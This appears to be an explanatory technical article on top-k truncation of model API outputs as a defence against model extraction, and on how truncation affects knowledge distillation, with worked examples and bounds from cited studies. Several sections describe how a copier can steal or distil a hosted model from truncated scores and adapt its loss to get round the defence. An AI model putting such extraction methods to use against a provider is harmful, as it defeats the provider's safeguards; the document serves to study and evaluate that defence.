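# Top-k truncation of model outputs as a defence against model extraction, and its effect on distillation

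## What does a model API return, and what does truncation remove?

A machine-learning model computes a score for each possible answer to an input. An image classifier scores every class, and a language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The company that runs the model usually keeps it private and lets customers query it through an API, an interface for other programs. Under top-k truncation, the API returns scores for only the k highest-scoring classes or tokens, called the head, and withholds the scores of the rest, called the tail. The extreme case is label-only output, which gives the name of the top class without any scores.

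Providers limit the scores they return partly for security. In model extraction, a customer saves a model's answers and uses them to copy its behaviour or work out its parameters. Returning fewer scores gives the customer less to train on. Anthropic has reported an industrial-scale extraction attempt against its Claude models (Ullah and Khojasteh, *ADS-C*, 2026).

Engineers who have full access to their own models also truncate outputs when copying them, mostly to save disk space. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, list published recipes that keep between 10 and 128 tokens per position, out of vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000. For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, the top 256 scores take 1,536 bytes per position and the full set takes 303,872. These experiments are relevant to the defence because the copy trains on the same kind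 of truncated scores.

### From logits to probabilities

The raw score is a logit. It can be any real number and means little by itself. The softmax function turns a model's logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. If a classifier with five classes, A to E, gives an image logits of 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1. These add up to 214.1, so the probabilities are about 0.693, 0.255, 0.035, 0.013 and 0.005.

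Adding the same number to all five logits changes none of these probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential and their sum by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. A's logit is 1 higher than B's, so A is about 2.718 times as probable as B, whatever the other three logits are.

A higher temperature shrinks the differences. At T = 2, the same logits give 0.489, 0.296, 0.109, 0.066 and 0.040. The ranking of the classes is unchanged, but the combined probability of C, D and E rises from 0.052 to 0.215.

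Many language-model APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities after softmax. In the example these are −0.367, −1.367, −3.367, −4.367 and −5.367. Each is the logit minus 5.367, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, so the gaps between classes are the same as between the logits. Someone who has the complete list can therefore apply softmax at any temperature and get the same probabilities as from the logits.

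### Why scores for wrong answers help a student

Knowledge distillation means training one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as a sum of two terms:

loss = CE(true label, student) + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student)

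CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives to the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) for a teacher distribution p and a student distribution q. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as q becomes a worse approximation of p. λ sets the weight of the teacher's outputs relative to the labels. An attacker often has no true labels for the inputs it sends. Ullah and Khojasteh's attacker trains on the KL term alone, so the student learns only from the API's scores.

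Suppose the image's true label is A. As a training target, that label is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, so B and E are equally wrong. In the teacher's distribution, B is about 55 times as probable as E. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which introduced temperature into distillation, gives the example of a BMW image. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". These ratios show which classes the teacher has found similar, which a student would otherwise need many more labelled images to learn.

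In their test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly, though only after they had raised its bias for that class by hand. It had learned most of what it needed about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

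The high temperature was used because a well-trained classifier gives the wrong classes scores close to zero. Ullah and Khojasteh measured the combined score of all the wrong classes and found a median of 0.0000008 in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and about 0.006 in one for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. At a temperature of 1, numbers that small have almost no influence on the KL term. Raising T for both teacher and student increases these scores enough to affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues multiplied this part of the loss by T² because its gradients shrink in proportion to 1/T². At very high temperatures, distillation becomes equivalent to matching the logits, once each set has been shifted to average zero.

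Seeing the lowest scores does not always help a copier. Training puts little constraint on very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise. When Hinton and colleagues shrank the student to 30 units per layer, it did best at moderate temperatures, between 2.5 and 4, which give these logits less weight than higher temperatures do. They took this to suggest that ignoring the lowest scores can help a student too small to absorb everything. If so, some truncation could be harmless to a copier, or even useful.

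A teacher's particular scores can help a student much more than soft targets alone, especially when training data is scarce. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation on CIFAR-100 with label smoothing, which softens the targets by spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong classes. With a tenth of the training images, a student trained on labels reached 35.4% accuracy. Label smoothing added 0.4 points and distillation added 25.5. With all the images, the gains were 0.5 and 2.1 points. This smaller gap could explain why it long seemed plausible that distillation helps mainly because soft targets keep the student from growing overconfident.

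The small-data result is closer to a copier's position. The teacher had trained on ten times as many images as the student, and its scores passed on some of what it had learned from the other nine tenths. Fang and colleagues also give a statistical reason, taken from earlier work, why scores help. A vector of probabilities is a less noisy target than a single label if the teacher's probabilities are close to the true ones. A very accurate teacher can therefore be a poor one to learn from if its probabilities are badly distorted.

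### What the copier is after

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker wants. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two goals that people often conflate. An attacker who wants to use or sell the copy needs accuracy on the task. An attacker preparing a further attack, such as a search for inputs that fool the original, needs fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same answer as the original on each input. The goals conflict wherever the original is wrong, because a faithful copy repeats its errors.

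A copied model can score nearly as well as the original on a task and still often give different answers from it on other inputs. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar et al., 2019) describes a copy of a question-answering model, trained on the original's answers to nonsense questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. On real questions, the copy scored 86.1 on F1, which measures the overlap between answers on a scale of 0 to 100, and the original scored 90.6. On new nonsense questions, the F1 between the copy's answers and the original's was only 59.2.

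*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that distillation raised the average performance of small language models by up to 10%. But in mathematical reasoning, a student's accuracy had no significant correlation with how often it agreed with its teacher.

Some of the disagreement between a copy and the original model occurs even without a defence. Jagielski and colleagues trained several copies of a clothing-image classifier on the same queries, varying only the random choices made in training. The copies agreed with the original on about 93% of test images and about 60% of inputs made of random noise. Using the original's random choices barely raised agreement on the test images. Researchers who measure 93% agreement under truncation therefore need to compare it with the agreement of a copy trained on untruncated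 outputs before crediting the defence with any of the disagreement.

The third goal is to recover the parameters. Exact recovery is impossible for many networks because different parameters can compute the same function. In a network of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. A copier can therefore hope only for parameters that behave identically, or for part of such a set. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates. Attacks of this kind solve equations, so they depend on precise scores. Jagielski and colleagues' version for small networks assumes raw logits to 64-bit precision. These attacks may still work under truncation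 that ruins a student model, and rounding the scores may stop them without harming the student.

### What each form of output leaves open

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) covers APIs that return anything from text alone to every logit, and gives 20 tokens as the usual maximum for scores. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API in 2024 that returned the full set of logits. APIs were tending to return less at that time. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, noted that an early GPT-3 API had returned the log-probability of every generated token, while the GPT-4 API then returned only text.

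For the five-class example and k = 2, the forms of output run roughly from most to least informative as follows.

| What the API returns | Response in the example | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | A 5, B 4, C 2, D 1, E 0 | Nothing about the distribution |
| Top-2 log-probabilities | A −0.367, B −1.367 | How C, D and E share 0.052 |
| Top-2 logits | A 5, B 4 | How much C, D and E hold in total, and how they share it |
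| Renormalised top-2 probabilities | A 0.731, B 0.269 | The same as for top-2 logits |
| Order of the top 2 | A, then B | Also the gap between A and B |
| Label | A | Also which class came second |
| One sampled answer | Usually A, sometimes another class | Almost everything, after a single draw |

Log-probabilities rank above logits because they reveal more when the list is truncated. Full lists of either describe the distribution equally well. But softmax divides by a sum over all the classes, and each log-probability includes that sum even when some classes are hidden. The log-probabilities of A and B correspond to probabilities of 0.693 and 0.255, which add up to 0.948, so the other three classes must hold the remaining 0.052, called the hidden tail mass. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, make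 the same point about real APIs, that top-k log-probabilities fix the hidden tail mass exactly and raw top-k logits do not.

Renormalisation rescales the retained probabilities to sum to one, which removes the information about how much probability the other classes received. Dividing 0.693 and 0.255 by 0.948 gives 0.731 and 0.269. A second classifier with logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives its bottom three classes a total probability of 0.129, two and a half times as much as the first, but its renormalised scores are also 0.731 and 0.269. Returning the top two raw logits does not solve this, because adding 1 to all five of the second classifier's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged and makes its top two logits 5 and 4, the same as the first classifier's.

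Two distributions can have the same renormalised top-k scores and still differ greatly. Khanbayov and Kurban construct two distributions over twelve tokens with identical renormalised scores for the top four. The other eight tokens hold 0.20 of the probability in one distribution and 0.60 in the other. The KL divergence between the two distributions is zero over the renormalised top four tokens and 0.335 nats over all twelve.

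In the five-class example, both kinds of truncation preserve the order of A and B and the gap of 1 between their logits, 5 and 4. Their log-probabilities differ by 1, and so do the logarithms of the renormalised scores, 0.731 and 0.269. The copier therefore receives correct information about A relative to B. It loses every comparison that involves C, D or E and, if the scores are renormalised, any sign of how much probability those classes hold.

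The share of probability that truncation removes varies widely between models. For a small Qwen3 language model trained on school mathematics, Nie and colleagues found that it averaged 17.6% at k = 20. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Ullah and Khojasteh measured, it would typically be less than a millionth, even at k = 1.

### Sampled text, and the other meaning of top-k

Sampled text is hard to place in this ranking because how much it reveals depends on the number of samples. A language model produces text by drawing one token at random from its distribution, adding it to the input and repeating. A single draw reveals far less than a list of scores, but over enough draws from the same input, the frequencies approach the full distribution, including its tail. For the example image, a sampled answer is A about 69 times in 100, B about 25 times, and one of the others about five times, whereas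 a label-only API returns A every time.

Zhao and Zhu compared how quickly a student learns from three kinds of access. They measured its error by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. With S possible inputs, V possible answers and n samples, the worst-case error falls as √(SV/n) when the student gets only sampled answers, as SV/n when it also gets each answer's probability, and as S/n when it also gets the full distribution. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many queries with sampled answers alone, but ten times as many with probabilities. With full distributions, the error doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, so the student needs far fewer queries when there are more than 100,000 tokens. The theorems treat every input as a separate problem, whereas real networks generalise from one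 input to another, so the results rank the kinds of access but don't predict how well a real network would perform.

They also found that a copier can waste the extra information. A natural-looking loss for the middle case, which weights each sampled answer by its probability, trains the student towards the square of the teacher's distribution, renormalised. In the five-class example, the student would give A a probability of 0.879 instead of 0.693.

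Text has another advantage over scores because a long answer can contain a whole chain of reasoning. Nie and colleagues found that a student learned much more of a teacher's mathematical skill from generated text than from top-k scores. Text's place at the bottom of the table therefore applies only to single draws.

"Top-k" can also refer to top-k sampling, a way of generating text in which the host keeps only the k most probable tokens before each draw, renormalises their probabilities, and samples from them. The subject here is top-k reporting, which limits the scores the API returns and need not affect the text. A host can use either without the other. If it samples only from the top two classes in the example, C, D and E never appear, and a copier who counts the answers will estimate the probabilities of the other two as 0.731 and 0.269. If it samples from all five but reports scores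 only for the top two, C, D and E still appear in about one answer in twenty.

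## How much of the distribution does a top-k response leave undetermined?

A copier who receives only the top k scores knows only that no hidden class scores higher than the lowest class on the list. Many distributions satisfy that condition, and Nie and colleagues work out how far apart two of them can be. They use an approach that econometricians call partial identification. As Molinari (2020) describes it in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, an analyst starts with every value that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions and reports how much each one narrows the range. Here the data are the scores in a single response, and the assumptions concern the hidden classes.

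### The range that raw logits allow

Suppose the API returns raw logits. Let V be the number of classes, t the lowest logit on the list, and Z the sum of the exponentials of the k logits on the list. A hidden class has a logit of at most t, so its exponential lies somewhere between 0 and exp(t). Together the V − k hidden classes add between 0 and (V − k)·exp(t) to the softmax sum. The hidden tail mass is greatest when every hidden class ties with the lowest class on the list, and it then equals

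Uₖ = (V − k)·exp(t) / (Z + (V − k)·exp(t))

Nie and colleagues prove that Uₖ is also the largest total variation distance between any two distributions compatible with the response. The logits on the list fix the ratios among the retained classes, so a distribution with hidden mass h must give each retained class 1 − h times its renormalised probability. Suppose two compatible distributions have hidden masses h and h′, where h is the larger. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. These differences add up to h − h′ over the retained classes and at most h + h′ over the hidden classes, with the maximum reached when the two distributions put their hidden mass on entirely different classes. The distance is therefore at most h, which can't exceed Uₖ.

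Two distributions reach this limit when one gives every hidden class zero probability and the other gives each of them the same probability as the least likely class returned.

In the five-class example with k = 2, the API returns logits of 5 and 4. Their exponentials, 148.4 and 54.6, add up to 203.0. C, D and E can contribute at most 54.6 each, or 163.8 together, so Uₖ is 163.8 / 366.8, about 0.447. The top-2 logits are equally compatible with all three of these distributions:

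| Distribution | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty tail | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The teacher's own | 0.693 | 0.255 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| C, D and E tied with B | 0.405 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

The teacher's distribution is much closer to the top row than to the bottom one. Its total variation distance from the empty-tail distribution is 0.052, which equals its hidden tail mass. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the total variation distance between a softmax distribution and its renormalised top-k version always equals the tail mass. The paper studies attention weights inside language models, but the proof applies to any softmax. A copier who treats the renormalised scores as the full distribution is therefore off by 0.052 here, although the response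 alone would have allowed an error of up to 0.447.

Uₖ depends on how low the last score on the list is. If the API also returned C's logit of 2, D and E could no longer score above 2, and Uₖ would fall from 0.447 to 0.066. It also depends on the number of hidden classes. Dividing the formula through by Z gives

Uₖ = (V − k)·r / (1 + (V − k)·r)

where r is the renormalised probability of the lowest class on the list, 0.269 in the example. Renormalised probabilities therefore leave exactly the same range as raw logits. And when V is very large, Uₖ can be close to 1 even if r is tiny.

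### What the range costs in KL divergence

A copier has to choose one distribution, and the usual distillation loss measures the error of that choice by KL divergence. The empty-tail distribution is a dangerous choice because, as Tzachristas and colleagues note, the divergence from the full distribution to the truncated one is infinite if the tail holds any probability. Reserving too much probability for the tail also increases the divergence, because it leaves too little for A and B.

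Nie and colleagues obtain a lower bound by asking how well a copier could do against only the two extreme distributions. In the example the best compromise reserves 0.177 for the tail and splits it evenly, so that A gets 0.602, B gets 0.221 and the others get 0.059 each. The error is then 0.194 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), whichever extreme is true. Any other choice does worse against at least one of them. For a general U between 0 and 1, the bound is

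log(1 + U·(1 − U)^((1 − U)/U))

The teacher's distribution may lie between the two extremes, and the compromise has a larger error on some of those distributions. If C tied with B while D and E had almost no probability, the same guess would be wrong by 0.237 nats. The figure of 0.194 nats is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error. The actual error can be smaller, and against the teacher's real distribution in the table it is only 0.084 nats.

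Nie and colleagues also derive an upper bound by limiting the error of a particular guess. The two bounds nearly meet when U is small. At U = 0.1 they are 0.038 and 0.040 nats, both close to U/e. At U = 0.91, which is realistic for a language model, they are 0.541 and 1.309 nats. The exact worst-case KL error is unknown when U is that large.

### Log-probabilities remove most of the uncertainty

Log-probabilities fix the hidden tail mass, so in the example every compatible distribution has the same probabilities for A and B and the same total of 0.052 for the rest. Two compatible distributions can still divide the 0.052 differently. If one gives it all to C and the other gives it all to D, the total variation distance between them is 0.052. Log-probabilities therefore reduce the range from Uₖ to the hidden tail mass.

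The same argument works for any k. Two distributions with the same top-k probabilities can differ by at most the probability left for the tail. They can differ by that full amount if the tail has enough classes for each distribution to spread this probability over a separate group, without any class exceeding the lowest top-k probability. A language model with more than 100,000 tokens outside the top k will almost always have enough.

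*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the OpenAI and DeepSeek APIs exposed the log-probabilities of the 20 most probable tokens. It turns such a list into a complete distribution by adding a token called "other" with the missing probability, and a copier can do the same. The much larger uncertainty measured by Uₖ applies when a host returns raw logits or renormalises the scores before returning them.

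Log-probabilities determine the hidden tail mass only at the temperature the API used, which is a problem for a copier who wants to distil at a high temperature. At T = 2, the three hidden classes in the example would hold 0.146 of the probability if C had the entire tail, and 0.228 if they shared it equally. The correct figure is 0.215, but the copier can't calculate it from the top two log-probabilities.

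For the same reason, truncation may remove useful information even when the hidden mass is very small. For Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 classifier, the top probability alone typically determines the distribution almost perfectly in total variation, but it gives no information about which wrong classes the teacher treats as similar.

### Measurements on language models

Nie and colleagues measured Uₖ on their mathematics-trained teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, for k from 5 to 100. Uₖ was 0.908 at k = 20 and 0.809 at k = 100, so returning five times as many scores reduced Uₖ by only about a tenth. For Llama-3.2-1B, from a different model family, Uₖ was 0.942 at k = 20 and stayed above 0.80 at k = 100.

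These values are high mainly because the vocabulary is large. Qwen3 has about 152,000 tokens. If the 20th token has 0.0065% of the renormalised probability, 152,000 tokens tied with it would hold about ten times as much probability as the whole list, which gives a Uₖ of 0.908. For the same k, the lower bound on the worst-case error is 0.538 nats per token. To bring this bound down to 0.1 nats, a host would have to reveal enough for Uₖ to fall to about 0.25, far below any measured value.

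However, no real model has 152,000 tokens tied for 20th place. This teacher's average hidden tail mass at k = 20 is 0.176, only about a fifth of Uₖ. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026), a paper on detecting false statements from log-probabilities, found even smaller tails in 12 other language models, where the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability and the top five between 88% and 98%. On those figures, a copier with top-20 log-probabilities would be uncertain about at most 5% of the distribution on average. The two papers used different models and text, so it's hard to say why their figures differ, and a host would have to measure how much its own truncation hides.

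### What a copier can assume about the tail

Uₖ differs from the hidden mass because real tails have a regular shape. In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) sorted the logits that ten open models, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, produced while processing novels. Over the top 2,000 tokens, the logits fell nearly linearly with the logarithm of the token's rank, with an average slope between 1.4 and 1.7 in every model. If a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens followed this pattern exactly with a slope of 1.5, the top 20 tokens would leave about 17% of the probability hidden, but Uₖ would be 0.999.

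A copier can use the pattern to fill in the tail. Narashiman and colleagues fitted a line to the top 100 logits and extended it over the rest of the vocabulary. On average, the result was within a total variation distance of 0.07 of the true ranked distribution, and within 0.03 when they started from 500 logits. So a copier with enough raw logits can estimate the hidden mass fairly well, though log-probabilities would have given it directly. They didn't test lists as short as 20, and they used small models that hadn't been trained to act as assistants.

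The reconstruction also doesn't identify the hidden tokens. It gives a probability for the token ranked 101st, for example, but not which token that is. This is a serious omission for a student that has to learn which words can follow which. Spreading the missing probability evenly over the hidden tokens, the safest guess in the worst-case analysis, doesn't make up for it. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that this trained a worse student than ignoring the tail altogether.

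Many teachers are fine-tuned versions of open-weight models. A copier who knows which model the teacher was tuned from can run it on the same input and see all its logits, which give information about particular hidden tokens. Nie and colleagues assume that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than ρ. The ceiling for each hidden token is then the base model's logit plus ρ, or t if that is lower. Suppose the base model in the five-class example gave C, D and E logits of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. With ρ = 1, their ceilings would be 2.5, 2 and 1.5 instead of 4, and the range would shrink from 0.447 to 0.106.

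For the Qwen3 teacher at k = 20, this assumption reduced the range from 0.908 to 0.492 with ρ = 1, 0.573 with ρ = 2 and 0.752 with ρ = 5. But the assumption was often false. At the median position, the largest change to a logit was 4.25, which multiplies a token's weight by about 70. At 21% of positions, the assumption failed even with ρ = 5. Nie and colleagues concluded that the unrestricted range was the relevant one for this teacher, which they had fine-tuned aggressively.

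Nie and colleagues' assumption might hold more often for a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of having the model imitate examples. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained each way. Reinforcement learning left the distribution almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one method and more than 98% with another, while training on examples changed it at far more positions. These results don't test the assumption directly, because the measure used gives little weight to improbable tokens and would barely change if a hidden token's logit rose by 5.

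Even if the assumption holds at most positions, it may help least at the positions that matter most to the copier. When the Qwen Pilot Team replaced a small number of the trained model's token choices with the base model's, the trained model's reasoning fell back to the base model's level. A copier who already owns the base model can learn little from the positions where the two models agree. The useful information is concentrated at the few positions where they differ, and the base model is a poor guide to the tail there.

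### From one response to a training set

The analysis so far concerns a single position in a text, but a copier may train on millions. Nie and colleagues show that the extra data don't reduce the worst-case error if the copier fixes the positions in advance and the teacher's distribution at each position is unrelated to its distributions at the others. In that case, each truncated list leaves a separate tail unknown, and the worst-case average error is the average of the worst-case errors at each position.

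Real teachers don't meet that condition, because the same parameters produce every response. A token in the tail after one prompt will be in the head after another, and a student can apply what it learns about the token there to other responses, as Hinton and colleagues' student did with the digit 3. The connections between responses can also be strong enough to support a mathematical learning guarantee. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) derives one, but it requires full lists of logits.

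In Nie and colleagues' distillation runs, one student trained on top-20 scores ended up an average of 0.414 nats from its teacher on held-out text, closer than the worst-case bound of 0.538. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound means that, for any guess a copier makes from one response, some teacher compatible with that response exists for which the guess is at least that wrong. The host's actual teacher usually has a much more predictable tail than the worst one the scores allow. A high Uₖ therefore shows that a copier can't reconstruct the distribution from that response without further assumptions, but it doesn't show that a student trained on many such responses will be poor.

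## Why can a student learn badly from top-k scores whose order is intact?

An attacker has to give the student a target for every class, including those the API hides. The simplest choice is to set the missing logits to minus infinity, which softmax turns into probabilities of zero. The retained classes keep their order and the gaps between their logits, but the target probability for every hidden class is wrong, and training teaches the student to reproduce these errors.

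### What the loss does to hidden classes

Training changes each of the student's logits by an amount that depends on the gradient of the loss. For KL divergence at a temperature of 1, the gradient for class i is qᵢ − pᵢ, the student's probability minus the target. Training therefore lowers a logit when the student's probability is above the target, raises it when the probability is below, and stops changing it when the two are equal.

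Let H be the total probability that the teacher gives to the head. If the copier truncates the distribution and renormalises it, the gradients are

head class i: qᵢ − pᵢ/H

tail class j: qⱼ

The student's probability qⱼ is always positive, so training on this response keeps lowering the logit of every hidden class. With the full distribution, the gradient would be qⱼ − pⱼ, and training would raise the logit whenever the student's probability fell below the teacher's. The student's probabilities for the head classes end up at the renormalised scores, which are too high by a factor of 1/H. In the five-class example with k = 2, those scores are 0.731 and 0.269.

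Skipping the renormalisation doesn't help. If the copier trains on 0.693 and 0.255 with zeros elsewhere, the gradients become H·qᵢ − pᵢ and H·qⱼ. These are the earlier gradients multiplied by H, so the student converges to the same distribution, slightly more slowly. Anshumann and colleagues derive the same result for language models, where the student learns scaled-up probabilities for the top-k tokens and zero for the rest.

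The gradients also sum to zero over all the classes, so pushing the tail scores down pushes the head scores up. Wang, Niu and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Dark Knowledge and Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss in Knowledge Distillation* that this coupling can damage the order of classes even without truncation. KL divergence compares each class with its own target and doesn't measure their order directly. When a student is too small to match every target, training concentrates on the largest errors, and this can disturb classes that the student already had nearly right.

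### How temperature enlarges the error

At a temperature of 1, the zeros in the example replace only 0.052 of the probability. A higher temperature moves probability from the head to the tail, so the zeros replace more.

| Target | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, full | 0.693 | 0.255 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| T = 1, top 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 4, full | 0.344 | 0.268 | 0.163 | 0.127 | 0.099 |
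| T = 4, top 2 | 0.562 | 0.438 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 20, full | 0.227 | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.186 | 0.177 |
| T = 20, top 2 | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 20, the tail should hold 0.558 of the probability, more than A and B combined. The truncated target still ranks A above B, but it gives them nearly equal probabilities and assigns zero to the other three.

If an untrained student gives each class a probability of 0.2, the full target produces a gradient of 0.005 for C and 0.023 for E. The truncated target produces 0.2 for both. Most of the training signal then pushes the student to separate the head from the tail, though the teacher barely distinguishes them at this temperature.

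The student can never bring the tail's probability to zero with finite logits. To get the tail's total down to 1%, it has to place the logits of C, D and E about 5.4 below A's at T = 1, and about 100 below at T = 20, even though the gap it should learn between A and B is still 1.

A student can also rank A and B in the wrong order and still have a very low loss. If it gives them 0.495 and 0.505 at T = 20, it predicts the wrong class, but its loss is only 0.0006 nats. A student that gets their ratio exactly right but gives 5% of the probability to the tail predicts the right class, yet its loss is 0.051 nats, more than 80 times as much.

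### The Stingy Teacher explanation

The idea that zeros alone could spoil distillation came from work on a different defence, the "Nasty Teacher", which is a classifier retrained to stay accurate while its scores mislead any student. The damage was hard to explain because those scores still put the correct class first. In *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022) noticed that the retrained models tended to produce sparse, noisy scores, and proposed that the sparsity did the harm. To test this, they built a "Stingy Teacher" by taking an ordinary classifier and replacing its logits outside the top few with minus infinity, which makes those classes' probabilities zero. The Stingy Teacher needs no retraining, and they report that it harmed students more than the Nasty Teacher did.

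One proposed explanation is that the retained logits still show which classes resemble one another, but the student can't tell those classes apart. A sparse, softened target gives several classes nearly equal probabilities instead of marking one as correct, as a hard label does. On this account, the student inevitably predicts the wrong class.

"Inevitably" is too strong, because temperature changes the probabilities but not the logit gap they imply. A student that matched the truncated target exactly at T = 20 would have learned that A's logit is 1 higher than B's, and at T = 1 it would give them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The failure must therefore come from imperfect training, and how likely that is depends on the copier's settings.

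Whether the targets are nearly tied depends mostly on the temperature, T. Ullah and Khojasteh measured the gap between the top two logits and found a median of 5.5 for their CIFAR-100 classifier. With k = 2, that gap gives targets of 0.996 and 0.004 at T = 1, 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 4, and 0.57 and 0.43 at T = 20. Only the last pair is close to the near-tie that the explanation depends on. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, the median gap was 14.4, which still gives targets of 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 20. But gaps vary widely within a dataset. A tenth of the CIFAR-100 images had gaps below 0.7, and their targets are nearly equal even at T = 4.

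The effect also depends on k, the number of retained classes. When k = 1, the target is an ordinary label at any temperature. For larger k, the probability of each retained class approaches 1/k as the temperature T rises. A student that had learned only which classes were retained would then pick the top one about once in k attempts. Raising k also reduces the probability hidden by truncation, which reaches zero when k equals V, the total number of classes. The explanation therefore predicts that a student will learn worst at a high temperature, with k somewhat above 1 and far below V.

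The third setting is the weight of the true label. Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, write the gradient for a student that also trains on labels. With Hinton's factor of T² included, it is

(1 − λ)(qᵢ − yᵢ) + λT(q̃ᵢ − p̃ᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, λ is the weight of the teacher's scores, and the tildes mark probabilities at temperature T. Suppose the student gives the tail no probability but still splits the probability evenly between A and B. If A is the correct class, the label term raises A's logit with a gradient of 0.5(1 − λ) at any temperature. The truncated target also raises it, with a gradient of 0.23λ at T = 1 and 0.25λ at T = 20.

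As T rises, the T² factor therefore keeps the signal that separates A from B at about the same strength, but the gradient on each hidden class grows. For a student that gives each class 0.2, it rises from 0.2λ at T = 1 to 4λ at T = 20. If the copier leaves out the T² factor, the teacher term is 400 times weaker at T = 20, and even a lightly weighted label can determine whether the student ranks A or B higher.

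A label helps less when the correct class is one of the hidden ones. If it is C, the label term raises C's logit with a gradient of 0.8(1 − λ) for the same untrained student, while the truncated target lowers it with a gradient of 4λ at T = 20. C's logit therefore falls whenever λ is more than about 0.17. Common recipes for image classifiers set λ far higher. *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss* (Guan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists several that give the label term about a tenth of the weight or less.

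A copier without true labels can use the teacher's highest-scoring class as the label instead, since every top-k list includes it. The copier also chooses the training temperature. An adaptive attacker, meaning a copier who knows about the truncation and adjusts the training to suit, can therefore avoid much of the harm Ma and colleagues describe.

### Four ways to treat the missing scores

The most direct fix is to change how the loss handles the hidden classes. In the table below, Q is the total probability the student gives to the head, and the last column shows the result of training in the five-class example at T = 1.

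| Treatment | Gradient, head class i | Gradient, tail class j | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, without renormalising | H·qᵢ − pᵢ | H·qⱼ | A 0.731, B 0.269, tail empty |
| Renormalised head, zeros elsewhere | qᵢ − pᵢ/H | qⱼ | A 0.731, B 0.269, tail empty |
| One bucket for the whole tail | qᵢ − pᵢ | qⱼ − (1 − H)·qⱼ/(1 − Q) | A 0.693, B 0.255, tail totals 0.052 |
| Loss on the head alone | qᵢ/Q − pᵢ/H | 0 | A 2.718 times as probable as B, tail unconstrained |

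The first two treatments cause the harm. The other two only leave information out.

With a single bucket, the copier adds up the student's probabilities for all the hidden classes and compares the total with the teacher's hidden tail mass. Anshumann and colleagues call the bucket a "ghost token" and show that it restores the correct gradient for every head class. The hidden classes share a correct total, but the response doesn't include how the teacher divides it among them, so the student divides it according to what it has learned on other inputs.

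A loss on the head (the retained classes) alone renormalises the teacher's and student's scores over those classes before comparing them, so hidden classes get zero gradient. The student learns the ratios between the retained classes but not how much total probability they should have. This loss works with any form of truncated score, including raw logits and renormalised probabilities, and at any temperature, because the ratios within the head are always known.

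The bucket needs the total probability of the hidden tail at the training temperature. Top-k log-probabilities give this only if the API uses the same temperature. *Sparse Knowledge Distillation* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) lists three workarounds. The copier can renormalise, assume a standard shape for the tail, or fill in the tail with the most even distribution that fits the known scores.

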